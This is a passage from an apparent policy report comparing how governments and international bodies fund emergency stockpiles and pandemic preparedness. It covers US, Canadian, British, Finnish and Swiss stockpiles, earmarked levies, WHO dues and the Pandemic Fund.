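Even the old budget was probably too small. If N95s cost $1 each and lasted five years, replacing 50 million of them would have cost $10 million a year, more than California saved by cutting the budget. With the old budget, the state would have kept the ventilators working for longer but still lost most of the masks.

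The state gave many of the ventilators to local hospitals and health agencies, without money to maintain them. By 2020 it no longer had the mobile hospital programme or a comparable ventilator reserve. It still had about 21 million N95s, all expired, and released some because expired masks were better than none.

### Canada and Ontario

Canada's federal government keeps a National Emergency Strategic Stockpile to support the provinces, which run most health care. Its managers expected provinces and hospitals to hold their own protective equipment, so the federal stock of masks was small.

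In 2019 the Public Health Agency of Canada closed a warehouse in Regina and threw away about two million N95s that had expired five years earlier, without replacing them. In 2021 the Auditor General of Canada found that the agency had no clear basis for deciding how much equipment to hold. Internal auditors had warned the agency about problems with the stockpile since at least 2010, and it had not fixed them when COVID-19 arrived.

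After SARS, Ontario bought about 55 million N95 masks, which should have made it the province least dependent on federal help. But it set up no regular programme to use or replace them, and in 2017 the province's auditor general found that more than 80 percent of the stockpile's supplies had expired. The province began destroying the expired supplies. An independent commission on COVID-19 in Ontario's care homes later found that the province had not replaced them before the pandemic.

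Successive Ontario governments let the masks expire over about a decade, while the federal government assumed that the provinces were prepared, so the loss is hard to attribute to a single budget cut.

### The United Kingdom's flu stockpile

The United Kingdom had a large stockpile in 2020, but had chosen its contents for influenza. The stockpile held antiviral drugs, antibiotics, masks, gloves and other protective equipment. The health department set the policy, Public Health England oversaw the stock, and contractors stored it.

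Flu drugs such as Tamiflu, an antiviral that does not work against coronaviruses, were one of the biggest expenses. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the government had spent £424 million on Tamiflu since 2006 and had written off £74 million of it because poor records left officials unsure whether the drugs had been stored properly during the 2009 pandemic.

The stockpile also contained no gowns. Government advisers recommended adding them in June 2019, but officials had not bought any when COVID-19 arrived, the National Audit Office found in 2020. Some respirators had passed their original expiry dates, and officials relabelled them after tests. British plans relied on buying more supplies during an emergency. In March 2020 France requisitioned masks from its manufacturers, one of which had just received a large order from the British health service.

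The COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concentrated on flu. There was reason to plan for flu, which had caused every pandemic of respiratory disease in the previous century. But gowns would have been useful against more diseases than Tamiflu, which works only against flu.

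### Money, contents and responsibility

These stockpiles failed for different reasons, and a larger budget would not have saved all of them.

| Stockpile | Money for replacement | Suitable goods for COVID-19 | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Short overall, though masks were cheap | Few, because most money went to anthrax and smallpox | Expert group did not meet from 2018 to 2020 |
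| France | Small compared with the cost of a crisis | Yes, until they expired or failed tests | Divided among the ministry, an agency and employers |
| California | Cut in 2011 | Yes | Passed to local bodies without money |
| Canada and Ontario | No regular replacement of masks | Yes, until they expired | Each government relied partly on others |
| United Kingdom | Available, but poorly matched to the threat | Some, but no gowns | Divided among several bodies |

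California is the clearest case of a government refusing to pay to maintain its stockpile. A fixed replacement budget, approved with the original purchase, would have made the maintenance money harder to cut, though a governor facing a $26 billion deficit might still have cut it.

More money for the British flu stockpile could simply have bought more Tamiflu. Basic equipment, such as gowns and respirators, is a safer purchase when nobody knows what the next disease will be. But it cannot treat diseases such as anthrax, so a government has to divide its money between basic equipment and specialised products, and review the division regularly.

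American law required such a review every year, but officials did not complete one for 2017, 2018 or 2019. They faced little consequence, which suggests that the legal duty to report was weak. The health department was reorganising the expert group at the time, and in October 2018 it moved the stockpile from CDC to ASPR. When the auditors asked for the plan for integrating it, staff said they had never seen one.

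It is hardest to tell who is responsible for stockpiling masks when each party can expect another to do it. The French state expected employers to keep masks, Canada's federal government expected the provinces to, and the United States expected the market to supply them. Each arrangement could have worked if someone had checked that the other party held the stock. Publishing quantities and expiry dates would help, but some governments keep them secret. The US health department treats many of its figures as sensitive, so outsiders may notice a shortage only when a state asks for supplies.

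### New products and rising costs

Every successful BioShield product can add to the stockpile's yearly costs, because the development authority pays for the first doses and the stockpile pays to replace them. The stockpile took on two such products in fiscal 2025 and expects up to eleven more by 2029, including Ebola treatments, a smallpox vaccine and drugs for radiation sickness. The table shows ASPR's July 2026 estimates of the cost of replacing these products.

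| Fiscal year | Replacement cost, millions |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $126 |
| 2026 | $142 |
| 2027 | $784 |
| 2028 | $810 |
| 2029 | $947 |

The estimated total is $2.8 billion. ASPR's accompanying text gives $854 million without explaining the difference, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain. The estimate also leaves out some of what the government's experts say the stockpile should hold.

Congress appropriated $1 billion for the stockpile in fiscal 2026, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. At that level, replacing the thirteen products alone would take almost 95 percent of the budget in 2029. The rest would have to cover storage, staff and the replacement of everything else in an inventory worth $11.9 billion. In recent years, about a third of the stockpile's spending has gone to costs other than products.

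The multiyear estimate of the stockpile's funding gap is based on the president's 2026 request of $750 million a year. At that level, funding would fall about $4.2 billion short of the $6.5 billion needed for 2027 to 2029. If Congress provides $1 billion a year through 2029, the gap falls to $3.5 billion.

Equipment bought in the COVID-19 surge has added other costs. By February 2022 the stockpile had about 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000 before the pandemic. Officials expected to pay $111 million a year, or roughly $700 per ventilator, under a five-year contract to store, repair and deploy them. The stockpile also had 626 million N95 masks, more than twice its target. The masks have a five-year shelf life, so those made in 2020 and 2021 would expire in 2025 and 2026.

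In fiscal 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and a third for products kept at very low temperatures. ASPR reported savings of almost $38 million that year and estimated $48 million for the next. Closing a warehouse is sensible if its goods have expired or exceed what the country needs. But ASPR is again giving priority to products with no commercial market, the policy that left the stockpile short of masks in 2020.

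ASPR is also encouraging states to build their own stockpiles. In 2025 it retired its federal medical stations, modular units that it originally bought with 250 beds each, and it has been offering them to state and local governments. Any state that accepts one will have to pay for storage and maintenance, the kind of expense that California stopped funding in 2011.

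## Levies and stocks that companies must hold

A government can keep preparedness out of its yearly budget by reserving a tax for it or by requiring companies to hold stocks of essential goods. Finland does both but relies heavily on the tax, while Switzerland relies heavily on company-held stocks. Both systems grew out of fear of war and blockade, so they cover food and fuel as well as medical goods. Because they cover so much, they have supporters even when few people are thinking about disease. Sums below are not adjusted for inflation unless stated.

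### Finland's emergency supply fund

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency manages a fund outside the state budget. The fund owns reserves of grain, fuel, medical supplies and industrial materials. It also pays for projects that help keep essential services running, such as work on ports, power networks and computer security.

Its reserved income comes from the strategic stockpile fee, which is legally a tax. The tax authority collects the fee with other energy taxes and passes it straight to the fund. Until March 2026 the fee was 0.68 cents on a litre of petrol, 0.35 cents on a litre of diesel and 0.013 cents on a kilowatt hour of electricity. A driver who used 1,000 litres of petrol a year paid €6.80 a year in fees.

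Finland also makes companies hold stocks. Drug manufacturers, importers and hospitals must store several months' supply of many medicines. About 50 companies share a duty to store natural gas, according to *Huoltovarmuus* (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, 2026), a release from the economy ministry. For some other goods, the agency instead negotiates with individual companies, which agree to hold more than their business needs, and the fund pays part of their interest and storage costs. In 2026 the government added materials for drug production and water treatment to this voluntary programme.

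### The fund in 2020

The fund supplied money quickly when COVID-19 arrived. Many of the lorries that bring goods to Finland travel on passenger ferries, and in March 2020 travel restrictions threatened to stop the ferries. The agency compensated shipping companies for three months to keep eight routes open, according to its annual review, *Vuosikatsaus 2020* (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2021). The agency credited the payments with keeping groceries available as usual. The National Audit Office of Finland also concluded that the pandemic had proved the fund's value as a source of fast money. It found that the most serious problems were in the supply of protective equipment for health care.

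Jarkko Sipilä, a crime editor at the broadcaster MTV Uutiset, wrote that hospitals were supposed to have their own masks, but many had fewer than the health ministry's guidance required. On 12 February the ministry asked the agency to buy €2 million of equipment. Tomi Lounema, the agency's chief executive, asked why his agency should make the purchase. A ministry official replied that the ministry had no money for it, according to Suomenmaa's *STM sysäsi vastuun maskihankinnoista HVK:lle ilman erillistä päätöstä*, a newspaper report based on police files.

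The agency did have money, and it had bought masks from ordinary suppliers during the 2009 flu pandemic. But by February 2020 there were hardly any masks for sale. The ministry's later requests ran to tens of millions of euros, and in late March the government ordered the agency to continue buying. Lounema warned officials that his organisation was not designed for such large and hurried purchases. He asked ministries to accept the risk of mistakes but received no answer.

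In April the agency paid a Finnish businessman €4.9 million for masks from China, and a state laboratory found that they did not meet hospital standards, according to ScandAsia's *Finnish prosecutor drops charges against payday lender over failed Chinese mask deal*. Officials said care homes could still use them. The Nomad Today reported that a bank in Estonia froze the agency's payment to a second supplier. Lounema resigned on 10 April, after the prime minister said she had lost confidence in him. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the agency's managers and dropped fraud charges against the businessman.

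The agency recovered fairly quickly. It set up a purchasing unit that spring, bought about a billion pieces of protective equipment during 2020, and signed contracts to keep some mask production in Finland. But in February, when experienced buyers would have been most useful, Finland had a fund worth about €2 billion and no organisation ready to spend it quickly on masks. The ministry had chosen the agency largely because it had cash, and nobody had corrected the hospitals' failure to hold their own stocks before the outbreak began.

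### A shrinking tax base

The stockpile fee brought in almost €48 million a year at its peak in the 2010s. Its revenue has since fallen below the cost of storing the stocks, according to figures in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*.

| Year | Revenue from the fee, millions | Cost of storing the stocks, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €37.7 | €40.9 |
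| 2024 | €38.4 | €39.3 |
| 2025 | €36.4 | €40.0 |

Revenue from the fee depended on people burning taxed fuel, and Finns were burning less of it. Suppose a family heats its house with 2,000 litres of oil a year, paying €7 in stockpile fees, and then installs a heat pump that uses 7,000 kilowatt hours of electricity. At the old rates its contribution falls to 91 cents, although it depends on emergency supplies as much as before. A family that switches to firewood pays nothing, because the energy tax does not cover wood. The fee was also fixed in cents per unit, so inflation reduced its value even where fuel use held steady.

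The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagar om ändring av bilagan* (2025), the bill that raised the fee, forecast that the old fee would raise about €36 million in 2026 and €33 million by 2030. That was less than two-fifths of the government's target of €91.9 million a year, the estimated cost of the fund's future duties at 2023 prices.

In the ten years before the bill, Finland's fee lost more than a quarter of its value after inflation, without anyone having to propose a cut or defend one in parliament. The American state and local preparedness grant, which depends on a yearly vote, lost about as much between 2009 and 2019.

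The agency's other income, including investment returns, had also fallen. It ran repeated deficits even after giving up some measures it considered important. It could not easily cover the deficits from its assets, because most of the fund's assets were stored goods, such as grain, and selling them could pay for storage for only a limited time.

### The 2026 reform

Finland changed the system on 1 April 2026. The fee on electricity rose from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt hour, more than six times the old rate. The fee on fuels now depends on their energy content. The old fuel rates had followed no consistent principle and conflicted with European Union tax rules. The average charge on fuels did not rise.

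Because the increase began in April, the National Emergency Supply Agency expected about €66 million in 2026 and the full €92 million in 2027 (*Funding*). Electricity supplied about a quarter of the revenue in 2024 and would supply more than 70 percent in a full year at the new rates. A household that uses 20,000 kilowatt hours a year, mostly for heating, pays about €18 more, including value added tax.

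The agency's running costs, about €25 million a year for its own staff and the administration of its networks of companies, moved to the state budget. The fund still pays for stocks, projects and crisis measures. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026) presented the change as part of a stronger financial base. The change does strengthen the fund, since the levy no longer has to pay salaries. But the salaries now depend on a yearly vote, and the government has capped administrative spending at its 2023 level. Finland now protects funding for its stocks better than funding for the staff who manage them, which is a risky choice after the experience of 2020.

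In January 2026 the agency said in *Lakiuudistus vahvistaa huoltovarmuutta* (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2026) that electricity would provide predictable and stable revenue. The bill presents that revenue as less certain. Households use more electricity in cold winters, and factories use less in recessions. The national grid company's two scenarios for 2035 put total consumption at 159 and 104 terawatt hours. If all of the difference were taxable, it would be worth about €47 million a year at the new rate, more than the whole fee raised in 2025. Electricity is still probably a better base for the fee than petrol and heating oil, because Finland is trying to use less of both.

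The new rate is also fixed in cents. The finance ministry decided against linking it to inflation, partly because the shrinking tax base mattered more and partly because yearly changes would complicate the tax tables. If revenue stays at €92 million and prices rise by 2 percent a year, after ten years it will buy what about €75 million buys at the start.

### The case against reserving the tax

The finance ministry, which prepared the same bill, included a detailed argument against the method the bill adopts. It argued that reserving the tax weakens parliament's control of the budget and ties spending to energy use instead of need. It preferred ordinary budget money, either voted each year or guaranteed by law. The government had also promised to top up the fund from the budget when the fee fell short, so the ministry argued that the reserved tax served little purpose. According to the bill,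 the final choice was political.

The Finnish record supports the ministry's view on stability, since the fee did not protect the fund from a long decline. But the ministry's alternative depends on parliament voting the fund enough money in quiet years, and the American preparedness grants show how easily a legislature can fail to do so. A reserved tax can still be useful as a minimum, with the budget adding money for new threats, but its rate has to be reviewed before inflation and changing habits erode the revenue.

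The National Audit Office of Finland was more concerned about how the agency used the money. Its December 2025 audit, *Funding base for security of supply*, found that the fund had paid for work that other authorities should have covered from their own budgets, such as the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre. Some authorities had not set aside money even for critical functions, and the agency had paid for them instead. The fund was directly displacing ordinary budget spending, since the state would presumably have needed these staff anyway.

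The auditors also thought the agency had stretched the legal meaning of emergency supply. They questioned whether a radio network for the police and other authorities should receive money from the fund without closer examination. A broad purpose helps a fund respond to new threats, as the ferry payments showed, but it also attracts ministries that are short of money.

Nobody could say how much the Finnish state spent on emergency supply in total, because ministries did not track it and the budget did not show which appropriations were for it. The government had set priorities in 2024 without estimating their cost or deciding what to give up if money ran short. The agency's chief executive controlled most of its internal rules, including those on risk management and on the companies the fund owned. The agency had not regularly reported these companies' risks to the economy ministry, even after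 changes to shipping agreements increased their debts.

The reform addresses some of this criticism. Running costs are now visible in the state budget, and a new steering group includes every ministry. But this means the ministries that benefited from the fund's generous spending now help to guide it. The auditors wanted the economy ministry to define the fund's proper uses more clearly, which would do more to stop such spending than the steering group.

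### Swiss compulsory stocks

Switzerland has few raw materials and no coast, and it suffered serious shortages in the First World War. Its constitution makes the federal government responsible for essential supplies when the economy cannot provide them itself. The government owns very little of the stock. The system works as follows:

1. The federal government decides which goods are essential and how long a normal supply must last. The list includes cereals, rice, sugar, cooking oil, fuels, fertiliser and some medicines, such as antibiotics and strong painkillers. Most stocks cover roughly three to four and a half months.
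2. A company that imports one of these goods, or is the first to sell it in Switzerland, must sign a contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. Very small companies are generally exempt. The contract sets the quantity, quality and place of storage.
3. The company buys the goods and owns them. It can borrow the money cheaply because the federal government guarantees the loan. If the company goes bankrupt, the government has a prior claim to the stock.
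4. Companies in each industry pay into a guarantee fund, usually an amount for each tonne they import or sell. A private association runs the fund under federal supervision.
5. The guarantee fund repays companies for storage and interest, and for some of the loss if the price of their stock falls.
6. In a shortage, the government allows companies to sell part of the stock to their usual customers. They refill it when supplies recover.

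An invented example shows what the guarantee fund does to prices. Suppose that Swiss companies sell 120,000 tonnes of rice a year and must hold four months' supply, or 40,000 tonnes. If each stored tonne costs 60 francs a year in rent and interest, the total cost is 2.4 million francs. The charge on each tonne sold is then:

40,000 × 60 ÷ 120,000 = 20 francs

The charge comes to 2 centimes on a kilogram of rice. If people eat less rice, the required stock shrinks along with sales, and the charge per tonne stays the same. The Finnish fee had no such link between sales and required stocks, so its revenue fell while the cost of the stocks did not.

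The guarantee fund also makes the duty fairer. Every seller pays into it, and only companies that hold stock get the money back. Otherwise, a company that stored its full share would have higher costs than a competitor that cheated. Companies can mix the compulsory stock with their commercial stock as long as the total never drops below the minimum, so the goods rotate through normal sales. This avoids much of the waste in a government warehouse.

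As with government stockpiles, rotation suits goods that people buy regularly, such as masks and antibiotics. People don't regularly buy smallpox vaccine, so a government that wants it still has to buy it.

### Swiss stocks after the Cold War

During the Cold War, Switzerland planned for many months of isolation. A 1982 law extended the stockpiling system beyond war to other severe shortages. In the 1990s the government reduced the quantities and dropped some goods altogether, because a long blockade had become unlikely and the stocks were expensive. A law that took effect in 2017 completed the shift from preparing for long isolation to covering short interruptions from any cause. In 2018, for example, the government released some of the compulsory fuel stocks when low water on the Rhine held up fuel barges.

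These reductions were mostly justified, since the threat had changed. Some decisions about individual goods were harder to defend. The state's alcohol monopoly had long kept a reserve of ethanol, which is needed for disinfectant. The reserve disappeared when Switzerland privatised the business in 2018, and disinfectant ran short in early 2020. Officials later arranged for companies to hold a new ethanol reserve.

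Switzerland's legal duty on companies to hold stocks was well designed, but it did not help with masks because it covered only a small number of respirators. The Swiss pandemic plan expected cantons and hospitals to keep their own masks and advised every resident to keep 50 at home. Few households followed the advice, many hospitals had too few masks, and the army's pharmacy had to buy them on the same overheated market as everyone else.

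After COVID-19 and a series of drug shortages, the government extended its monitoring of medicines and took steps to enlarge the stocks. It also gave the supply office more staff and set out to replace its part-time head, who traditionally came from business, with a full-time one.

Removing goods from the list can be just as hard. In 2019 the supply office proposed ending the compulsory coffee stock, arguing that coffee contains almost no calories and is not essential to life. Coffee companies and much of the public objected, and the stock survived. The companies received money from the guarantee fund for storing coffee, which may have influenced their view. Legal duties protect a stock from cuts in quiet years partly because they give companies a financial interest in keeping it, whether or not the stock is the best use of the money.

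### The 90-day oil rule

The best-known stock rule crosses borders. After the oil embargo of 1973, a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to keep emergency oil reserves. Each member must hold at least 90 days of net imports, based on the previous year:

required stock = net imports in the previous year ÷ 365 × 90

A country with net imports of 36.5 million tonnes, for example, must store 9 million tonnes. A country that exports more oil than it imports has no obligation. Members can choose how to comply. Some governments own the oil, some require companies to hold it, and others use a special agency that borrows money and charges oil companies a fee.

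The rule has lasted half a century, including long periods when oil was cheap and plentiful. It helps that the obligation is a single number, and that members report their stocks every month and the agency publishes the results, so a finance minister who wants to sell the reserve knows that other governments will notice. Members have also released oil together several times, including during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so voters and officials have seen the reserve used.

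Enforcement is weak. Australia fell below 90 days in 2012 and stayed there for years without being fined or expelled. Publicity alone was evidently enough to make most members comply, but not all. In the European Union, a separate directive makes a similar stock requirement legally binding, and the European Commission can take countries that breach it to court.

A similar rule for pandemic goods would need a different measure. Oil shortages usually come from a loss of supply while demand stays roughly normal, so 90 days of imports lasts at least 90 days. In a pandemic, demand for masks jumps, and if hospitals use ten times as many, a 90-day stock lasts nine days. The requirement would have to be based on expected use in an outbreak, which experts can dispute far more easily than last year's oil imports. Governments could still copy the monthly reporting, which would have exposed the empty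 mask reserves of 2020 well before anyone needed them.

### Three American levies

The United States has reserved taxes for specific purposes in other fields. The three taxes below had very different results, largely because of when each one ended and who could spend the money.

| Levy | Charge | Is a yearly vote needed to spend it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury tax, from 1988 | 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented | Not for compensation | Still in force, with a balance of over $4 billion by the early 2020s |
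| Superfund taxes, from 1980 | Charges on oil and chemicals, and later on company profits | Yes, until the 2021 reform | Lapsed at the end of 1995 and partly returned in 2022 and 2023 |
| Nuclear waste fee, from 1983 | 0.1 cent per kilowatt hour of nuclear power | Yes | Stopped in 2014, with a balance of over $40 billion by the early 2020s |

Congress created the vaccine injury programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. People who suffer certain injuries after a routine vaccination can claim compensation from a trust fund without proving that anyone was at fault, and manufacturers are protected from most lawsuits. A tax on vaccines pays for the trust fund. The tax expired at the end of 1992, but Congress restored it in August 1993 and made it permanent. It has survived since then because claimants and manufacturers both benefit, the tax is small, and eligible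 claimants have a legal right to payment.

The fund has usually collected more than it pays out, and it lends the surplus to the Treasury. The money was well protected, but Congress seldom reconsidered its purpose. Lawyers for injured people argue that Congress should use the surplus to improve the programme. The maximum payment for a death is still $250,000, as in 1986, although inflation has cut its value by almost two-thirds. A shortage of officials to decide cases has also caused long delays.

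Congress also never added COVID-19 vaccines to the tax, so injury claims went to a separate programme that depends on appropriations. By 2025 that programme had compensated only a few dozen of the more than 13,000 people who had filed claims. Besides money, the obstacles included a one-year filing deadline and a demanding standard of proof.

Superfund pays to clean up toxic waste sites when the polluter has disappeared or cannot pay. Congress set an end date for the programme's taxes and did not renew them, so they lapsed on 31 December 1995. Industry had complained that careful companies were paying for the pollution of others. The programme drew on its savings for several years and then on general revenue. Congress's auditors found that the programme's yearly appropriations fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, in constant 2013 dollars.

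Congress brought back the tax on chemicals from July 2022 and the tax on oil from January 2023, after a gap of about 27 years. It also allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to spend the proceeds without a further vote. The programme's ordinary appropriation then fell by more than half, from about $1.28 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $540 million in 2024, because appropriators counted on the new revenue. This is much clearer evidence of dedicated money displacing ordinary funding than anything available for the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

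A levy can raise money faster than anyone can agree to spend it, as the nuclear waste fee did. Power companies paid the fee so that the federal government would take their used fuel from 1998 and bury it. Their customers ultimately paid about $750 million a year. But Congress still had to appropriate the money, and under its budget rules spending it competed with other programmes, while the fee income made the deficit look smaller, so legislators had a reason to collect the fee and leave the balance unspent.

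Opposition to the planned site at Yucca Mountain was a bigger obstacle than money. Nevada fought the site, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. In 2013 a court told the government to stop charging for a service it had no plan to provide, and the fee fell to zero the following May. By then the government was also paying power companies damages for the missed deadline, using general revenue instead of the waste fund. Those payments have since passed $10 billion.

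The nuclear waste money was protected on paper, since it never went to highways or hospitals and it earned interest. But the balance consists of Treasury bonds, so the government would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending to use it. A fund can therefore have a retention rate close to zero even when its whole balance remains.

Most of Finland's €2 billion balance is in grain, fuel and other goods that the country can use in a crisis. The agency may also borrow up to €600 million if the government permits it. Even while unused, the stocks serve the purpose the public paid for, provided that someone checks their condition.

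### Costs passed to consumers

Levies and compulsory stocks move the cost of preparedness from taxpayers to customers, who are mostly the same people. The cost per person is small. Finland's new fee will cost about €16 per resident a year, and Swiss compulsory stocks cost roughly 12 to 14 francs per resident in the late 2010s. The Finnish government estimated that the fee increase would reduce households' disposable income by about 0.01 percent on average, with similar effects at every income level.

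The cost is less evenly spread among companies. Industry will pay almost half of the Finnish increase, and the total tax per kilowatt hour will more than double for factories on the lower electricity tax rate. Seventeen of the 21 business groups and companies that commented on the bill opposed the higher charge on electricity. Some pointed out that certain power companies already pay to hold compulsory fuel stocks and so contribute twice. Others objected that Finland was taxing clean, mostly domestic electricity to insure against shortages of imported goods.

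Stocks that companies must hold are harder to scrutinise than a levy, because most of the cost does not appear in public accounts. The Finnish auditors could not establish what companies spend on emergency supply beyond their normal precautions, though they were sure that the fund could not afford to cover it. Parliament can impose such a duty without funding it, so the duty is attractive when budgets are tight, and it is easy to extend too far. The Swiss guarantee funds reduce this problem, because each industry must calculate the cost of its stocks before it can set the charge.

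## International funds and membership dues

International preparedness funds receive only what governments choose to give, because no international body can tax a government or seize its money the way Finland can enforce its stockpile fee in court. A fund with two dozen donor governments also depends on budget decisions in all of those countries, while CDC has to persuade one legislature each year. Most of the people the fund protects can't vote in the donor countries.

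Governments usually announce a pledge long before they pay it. KFF's *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments* (2024) notes that an American pledge needs the approval of Congress, and may go unpaid even after Congress approves the money. The United States pledged $6 billion for 2023 to 2025 to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It had paid only $3.12 billion, although Congress had approved the money, according to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*.

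Sums below are in US dollars and not adjusted for inflation unless stated.

### Dues at the World Health Organization

Membership dues, which WHO calls assessed contributions, are the closest thing to a tax in international health. WHO's members set a total every two years, and each country owes a fixed share of it. The shares follow the United Nations scale, which is based on each country's share of world income, with discounts for poor and heavily indebted countries and a cap of 22 percent for the largest payer. A country with a 5 percent share owed about $24 million a year in 2022 and 2023. WHO can't force a member to pay, but it can suspend the vote of one that falls two years behind.

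World Health Organization (WHO) members kept their dues almost flat for decades, and by 2020–21 dues supplied only about 16 percent of the budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary donations, which donors usually restricted to purposes they chose. In May 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps until they equalled half of the 2022–23 base budget, which excludes emergency appeals, by 2030–31 at the latest. Each step needs a new vote. Members approved a 20 percent increase in 2023 and another in 2025, which brought annual dues for a country that owes 5 percent of the total to about $34 million.

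President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States did not pay its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million, before leaving. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it promised in law that the country would meet its obligations for the current financial year before withdrawing. The administration denied that this made payment a condition of withdrawal. WHO has little besides such promises to rely on for payment.

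The two increases roughly made up for the loss of American dues. They raised total dues by 44 percent, so without the 22 percent American share, the total is still about 12 percent above its 2022–23 level. It would be higher if WHO redistributed that share among the remaining members. Inflation has probably cancelled most of the 12 percent gain.

WHO lost more in donations than in dues. The United States had supplied 34 percent of WHO's money for health emergencies in 2024–25, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. WHO expected its staff to shrink from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement* notes that WHO also cut its proposed 2026–27 budget by 21 percent, even after members had agreed to raise their dues.

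WHO's smaller budget makes its progress on membership dues look better than it is. Excluding the United States, dues come to roughly a quarter of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27, up from about a fifth in 2022–23. If WHO had kept the $5.3 billion budget it first proposed, the share would still be about a fifth.

Dues matter more to preparedness than their size suggests, because WHO can spend them on work that donors neglect. In February 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that WHO had raised 85 percent of its base budget but that restricted donations still left "pockets of poverty", including in emergency preparedness. Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026) also reports his view that WHO would have been far worse off without the higher dues. That seems right, since the other members' dues kept rising while donations fell, although the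 dues system did not prevent its largest payer from leaving.

### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022 and gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It has no dues. It is meant mainly to pay for work before an outbreak, unlike the World Bank's pandemic insurance or WHO's contingency fund. Donor governments and recipient countries have equal representation on its board.

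By February 2024, contributors to the Pandemic Fund had signed agreements for $1.685 billion, and the United States had pledged another $250 million, according to the fund's minutes (Pandemic Fund, 2025). Investment income brought the total to about $2 billion. The fund then set out to raise another $2 billion over two years, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan*. It announced $982 million at a pledging event in Brazil that autumn, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

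Some of the $982 million was probably not new. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) shows total pledges and contributions of $2.672 billion in June 2025, only about $737 million more than in February 2024. The $245 million gap between the $982 million and this increase is close to the $250 million American pledge that the fund had already counted. By June 2026 the total had reached nearly $3 billion from 28 contributors, according to a Pandemic Fund factsheet (2026). That is a little over half of the new money the fund had wanted.

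The World Bank's accounts also show how far the money had travelled by 30 June 2025.

| Stage | Millions |
|---|---|
| Pledged or signed | $2,672 |
| Signed | $2,255 |
| Received from contributors | $1,732 |
| Approved for projects, fees and administration | $925 |
| Transferred for projects | $225 |

The United States accounted for all $417 million in unsigned pledges. It had pledged $1.117 billion and, by that date, had signed and paid $700 million, or 63 percent. Every other contributor had signed for its full pledge, though many were paying in instalments. The title of the US Treasury's *United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution* (2024) had given only a maximum amount and described the contribution as planned. A year later, the American representative abstained from a board decision because the government was reviewing its ties with international organisations.

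The low figure for transfers is partly to be expected, since projects run for several years and agencies draw the money as they need it. Cash already in the trust fund was also safe from the next round of budget cuts in donor countries, but it had not yet paid for any training or laboratory equipment.

### Grants and matching money

The Pandemic Fund awarded $855 million to 47 projects in its first two rounds and $499.6 million to another 20 in February 2026. In one part of the third round, applicants submitted 98 proposals worth $1.9 billion, but the fund had only about $978 million for that round and later ones, according to its minutes (Pandemic Fund, 2025).

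Applicants to the Pandemic Fund are expected to contribute their own money, called co-investment, and to bring in money from international partners, called co-financing. The fund says that $1.4 billion in grants has "unlocked" $4.0 billion from countries' budgets and $6.1 billion from partners, or more than seven dollars for each dollar granted. That ratio measures new spending only if none of the matching money would have gone to the same work without the grants. If, hypothetically, four-fifths of it would have, each dollar granted brought in only about $1.40 more.

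Matching rules also favour countries that already have money. In June 2025 the board decided that, between otherwise equal proposals, it would prefer those with more matching funds. At the same meeting it discussed requiring less matching from the countries with the highest risk and greatest need. The fund opened a pilot round for high-risk countries in April 2026. It had earlier agreed to aim such a round at countries that had never received a grant, and to allocate money to them in advance. This approach accepts a lower ratio of matching funds to grants in order to reach places where an outbreak is more likely to go unnoticed.

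The Ebola outbreak of 2026 exposed another weakness, which is that an emergency can draw money away from preparedness projects. In May the board made available up to $220.6 million for the emergency. Up to $175.7 million of that would come from changing the plans of projects already under way in nine countries, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). The $175.7 million is about an eighth of all the grants the fund had awarded. The money was still meant for surveillance, laboratories and health workers, so part of it may build lasting capacity. But Kenya or Zambia may have to postpone work planned for the next disease, much as American health departments did when CDC took their grant money for Zika.

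### The G20 panel's plan

The Pandemic Fund is a small version of a bolder proposal. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 group of large economies recommended $15 billion a year in new international money for at least five years. It wanted $10 billion of this to go through a new Global Health Threats Fund and the rest to WHO and other existing bodies. Governments would contribute to the new fund on a scale agreed beforehand, so finance ministries would know their bill and could see whether others had paid theirs.

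G20 leaders set up a task force that October but did not adopt the scale. In 2022 they settled for the World Bank fund, which relies on voluntary contributions. By June 2025 it had received about 6 percent of what the panel's proposed fund would have raised in the same time.

The table helps explain the resistance. It applies the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027 to the $2.672 billion in the World Bank's accounts. The panel did not propose this exact scale, so the last column is only an illustration.

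| Country | Actual pledge, millions | United Nations share | Pledge under that scale, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,117 | 22.0% | $588 |
| China | $50 | 20.0% | $534 |
| Japan | $120 | 6.9% | $185 |
| Germany | $176 | 5.7% | $152 |
| United Kingdom | $33 | 4.0% | $107 |
| Italy | $164 | 2.8% | $75 |

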